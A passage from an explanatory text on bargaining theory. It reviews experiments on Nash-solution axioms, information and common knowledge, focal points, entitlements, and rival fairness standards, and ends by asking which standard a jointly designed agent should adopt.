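Roth and Malouf then let players divide chips directly. In some games, the first player could gain two chips for each chip the second gave up. A division of 50 chips each was still on the frontier, but scale invariance required 75 for the first player and 37.5 for the second. Players who knew only what their own chips were worth mostly divided the chips equally. The average gap between their shares ranged from 2 to 7 chips across versions of the game, far below the required gap of 37.5.

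When a chip was worth 1 cent to one player and 3 cents to the other, and both knew this, they gave more chips to the player whose chips were worth 1 cent. Of 41 Pareto optimal agreements in these games, 37 were between an equal split of the chips and an equal split of the money.

The results fit the other axioms better. Across all conditions, 164 of 177 agreements were Pareto optimal. Limiting the second player to 60 chips made no significant difference, as independence of irrelevant alternatives requires. Scale invariance failed, although theorists had mostly regarded it as a technicality about units and had argued for decades about independence.

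The limit also makes the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions differ. If one player can get up to 100 chips and the other at most 60, and each chip one gains is a chip the other loses, the Nash solution is 50 to 50 and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is 62.5 to 37.5. When chips were worth the same to both players, the average lead in this game was under 2 chips. This favors the Nash solution as a prediction, though the players may just have wanted an equal split.

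People who like equality may still reject the waste that the egalitarian solution allows. In another game, one player could have at most 60 per cent of the tickets and the other at most 30 per cent, with no trade-off between them. The egalitarian solution gives each player 30 per cent. In 17 of 19 trials the players agreed on 60 and 30, and in only one on 30 each. If Ann and Ben choose equal gains, they will probably want a version of the rule that lets one of them take what the other can't use.

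### Who knew which prize

In *The Role of Information in Bargaining*, Roth and Murnighan (1982) tested which player's knowledge of the other's prize affected the outcome. One player could win $20 and the other $5. In the experiment's four versions, neither player knew the other's prize, only the $20 player did, only the $5 player did, or both did.

The researchers also varied whether what each player was told about the prizes was common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge between two people if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that, and so on. To create common knowledge, the researchers gave both players the same instructions, which explained what each would be told. The other players were told only that their opponent might or might not know their prize.

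Equal expected winnings attracted agreements only if the $5 player knew both prizes. In the four conditions where the $5 player didn't, agreements had a single peak at 50 tickets each. In the other four, there was a second peak at 20 tickets for the $20 player and 80 for the $5 player. The lecture slides *Nash Bargaining* give the share of negotiations that failed:

| Who knew both prizes | Common knowledge | Not common knowledge |
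|---|---|---|
| Neither player | 14% | 8% |
| Only the $20 player | 20% | 17% |
| Only the $5 player | 19% | 33% |
| Both players | 17% | 26% |

Talks failed most often when only the $5 player knew both prizes and couldn't tell what the $20 player knew. Suppose Ben says his prize is only $5, and Ann doubts him because she has no other information about it. Ben can't tell whether she is really unsure or is pretending in order to get more tickets, so he may hold out against an honest opponent.

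Common knowledge didn't always help, since talks failed more often with it when neither player knew the other's prize. Roth finds a significant rise in failures only where the $5 player knew both prizes and this wasn't common knowledge. In that case, the $5 players got better terms when they reached agreement, but more talks failed, and the two effects cancelled out. For example, a $5 player who gets half the tickets when 8 per cent of talks fail has a 46 per cent chance of winning. If a third of talks fail, the player needs about 69 per cent of the tickets in each agreement to have the same chance, which leaves the $20 player with a chance of about 21 per cent.

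Crawford (2013), in *Behavioural Economics*, points out that the $20 players didn't behave as if they were trying to be fair once they had the facts. When it was common knowledge that only they knew both prizes, they usually refused to reveal their own prize. Many of the $5 players wrote that they suspected unfair treatment, but most accepted 50 tickets rather than risk getting nothing.

A defender of the standard theory could also argue that the players care about more than their own prizes, so a ticket's utility can depend on what they know. If Ben minds getting half the tickets when Ann's prize is four times his, learning her prize changes his utility for an even split. His concern about fairness would then already be part of his utility function, and the experimenters would have measured that function wrongly. The ticket experiments can't fully exclude this, so we also need cases where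 a feature guides people's choices even though they have no reason to care about it.

### Focal points

Fairness can influence a negotiation even if neither side values it, because each side has to guess what the other will accept. Crawford explains this with a game in which both players state a demand at the same time. They get what they ask for if the demands are compatible, and nothing otherwise. On their usual frontier, Ben should demand 4 if he expects Ann to demand 8, and 5.33 if he expects her to demand 5.33. Every point on the frontier can be an equilibrium, so the result depends on what each player expects the other to demand.

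The economist Thomas Schelling called an outcome a focal point if it stands out enough for people to settle on it without agreeing on it beforehand. The American Economic Association recounts his best-known example, in which he asked students where and when they would try to meet someone in New York City if they couldn't communicate. Many chose noon at the clock in Grand Central Station.

Schelling thought the same reasoning applied to people with opposed interests. Two army commanders who want to avoid a battle might both stop at a river, even if this leaves one of them with much less land. The commander who gets less land accepts the river because no other line is as obvious. Talking doesn't necessarily remove the problem, because if there is a deadline, each side must finally decide whether to give way without hearing from the other again.

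Equal division is an obvious focal point, but people may also choose it because they dislike inequality or fear punishment. In the ultimatum game, proposers typically offer 40 to 50 per cent, and responders often reject offers below 20 per cent. Isoni, Sugden and Zheng (2020), in *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games*, argue that labels such as "heads" give a cleaner test of focal points, because hardly anyone prefers a payoff for its label.

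They describe an experiment by Cooper and co-authors in which two players each chose between two options. If their choices matched, one player got 600 points and the other 200, and each option favoured a different player. If they didn't match, both got nothing. The matching outcome that favoured the first player occurred in only 19 per cent of games. The researchers then made that player more prominent in several ways:

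- The first player could decline to play and take 100 points for each player, which is less than either gets from any match. The first player's favourite outcome then occurred in 63 per cent of games.
- The first player chose first, but the second couldn't see the choice. The figure was 62 per cent.
- The first player could send a message about the choice, without being bound by it. The figure was 96 per cent.

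These changes left the players' payoffs from a match the same and only made it easier to guess whose favourite both would choose, so the first player's position settled a choice that the payoffs did not.

Labels can also fail to help players coordinate when each option favours one of them. In a 2008 experiment by Crawford and co-authors, players tried to match on one of two options called X and Y. When every match paid both players $5, 76 per cent chose X, which gives two random players a 64 per cent chance of matching. The researchers then changed the payoffs so that X paid one player $5.10 and the other $5, and Y did the reverse. The expected matching rate fell to 38 per cent, below the 50 per cent that tossing coins would have achieved. It was 46 per cent when the favoured player got $6 and 47 per cent when the favoured player got $10.

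### Contributions and entitlements

Some cues fall between an arbitrary label and a reason. Isoni and colleagues describe an experiment by Mehta and co-authors in which two players each received four cards from a set of four aces and four twos. The four aces were worth £10 as a complete set and nothing otherwise, so players who each held some of them had to agree on how to divide the money. The number of aces each player held was random.

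When each player had two aces, 95 per cent of players demanded £5. When one player had three aces and the other had one, only about half of each group demanded £5. Of the players with one ace, 33 per cent asked for £2.50, in proportion to their share of the aces. Of those with three aces, 12 per cent asked for the proportional amount, £7.50, and another 24 per cent asked for £6.

The cards gave the players two plausible standards, equal shares and proportional shares, and a pair loses money when each player follows a different one. At these rates, in a random pair where the first player has three aces and the second has one, there is about a 17 per cent chance that the first demands £6 or £7.50 while the second demands £5, so both get nothing. There is about the same chance that the first demands £5 and the second £2.50, which leaves a quarter of the money unclaimed.

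People hold on more firmly to claims they feel entitled to. Gächter and Riedl (2005), in *Moral Property Rights in Bargaining with Infeasible Claims*, study claims that can no longer be met in full. They consider such claims common in labour relations, international conflicts and welfare state reforms. In their experiment, these claims strongly affected opening offers, concessions, how long bargaining lasted and whether it ended in agreement.

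Suppose a firm has promised Ann $60 and Ben $40 but has only $50 left, which they must agree to divide. The promises don't change which divisions are feasible, but they add new standards for judging them. Dividing the money in proportion to the promises would give Ann $30 and Ben $20, while making their losses equal would give Ann $35 and Ben $15. Ben can still argue for $25 each. An appeal to fairness may therefore contain information about the past that the utilities lack, but the parties can still disagree about which division that information supports.

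### Picking the argument that suits

A negotiator can also choose a standard because it favours his side. The economist Nalebuff, in *A Perspective-Invariant Approach to Nash Bargaining*, recalls negotiating for a small company with a partner 2,000 times its size. Together they could save $5 million on ingredients. The larger company asked for $4 million of this, because money mattered less to it and it needed a larger share to benefit equally. Nalebuff's side replied that if money mattered so little, the larger company could easily give up $4 million. The first argument equalises gains and the second equalises sacrifices. They start from the same fact and lead to opposite divisions. (The larger company eventually bought the smaller one.)

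Nash's own axioms don't settle this choice. If we apply them to what Ann and Ben gain over disagreement, the outcome is (8, 4). If we apply them to what each gives up from their best payoff, the outcome is (6, 5). Along the frontier, Ann gives up between 0 and 12 and Ben between 0 and 6. Rescaling both ranges to run from 0 to 1 makes the frontier symmetric, so each should give up half of their range. Even if both accept every axiom, Ann will want to apply them to gains and Ben to sacrifices.

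Nalebuff looks for solutions that give the same answer from both perspectives. Under a weaker form of independence, these solutions must lie between the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and relative utilitarianism. For Ann and Ben, this range runs from (6.86, 4.57) to (12, 2), so they could still disagree widely about which outcome to choose.

Nalebuff thinks the argument for equal sacrifices wins in practice, and cites Nydegger and Owen's experiment with chips. But Roth and Malouf report that those pairs chose exactly equal gains of 40 cents, while equal sacrifices would have given them 20 and 80 cents. Nalebuff acknowledges that equal gains did better in Roth and Malouf's own data. In the game with prizes of $20 and $5, equal sacrifices of expected winnings would give the $20 player 80 per cent of the tickets, and Roth reports no cluster of agreements at that division. Any player could have made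 the equal-sacrifice argument, but the players didn't seem to find it as credible as the argument for equal winnings.

### Whether a joint agent should use the standard people accept

To predict what Ben will accept, Ann should find out what he considers fair as well as what he wants. The experiments are good evidence for this, although most involved small sums and strangers. It is much less clear that a joint agent should adopt whichever standard people find easiest to agree on.

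Experience can create the standard that bargainers use to judge a division. In Roth and Schoumaker's experiment, players bargained over lottery tickets that set their chances of winning a prize. Both knew that one player's prize was $40 and the other's was $10. In two of the three groups, the opponents in the first 15 of 25 games were secretly computers. These were programmed to allow the $40 player about 20 per cent of the tickets in one group and about half in the other. The players then faced real people from their own group, and could see how their opponent's last five games against the computer had ended. Players with different expectations got different payoffs, although the prizes and rules were the same. A division can therefore be stable because people have learned to expect it, even if it isn't fair.

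Focal points can also be unjust. Isoni and colleagues describe experiments by Holm in which players learned only whether their opponent was a man or a woman. In Sweden, both men and women insisted on their own favourite outcome more often when their opponent was a woman. This helped mixed pairs to coordinate, but to the women's disadvantage. Schelling's reasoning explains why a woman in this position might give way, but it isn't a reason for Ann to accept less when she and Ben design a joint agent.

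Ann and Ben may do better to ask why a standard appeals to them. If Ben wants more because he did most of the work, they can discuss that and decide whether it should count. If the standard appeals only because everybody expects it, it may still be a sensible way, like a coin toss, to break a tie between outcomes they consider equally fair.

They can also ask whether they would still accept the standard if neither were hiding anything. The even split of tickets often fails this test when only the $20 player knows both prizes, since the $5 player might ask for more after learning the other prize. But even with full disclosure, players don't all settle on one standard. When both players knew both prizes and this was common knowledge, agreements clustered at two different divisions, and 17 per cent of negotiations failed.
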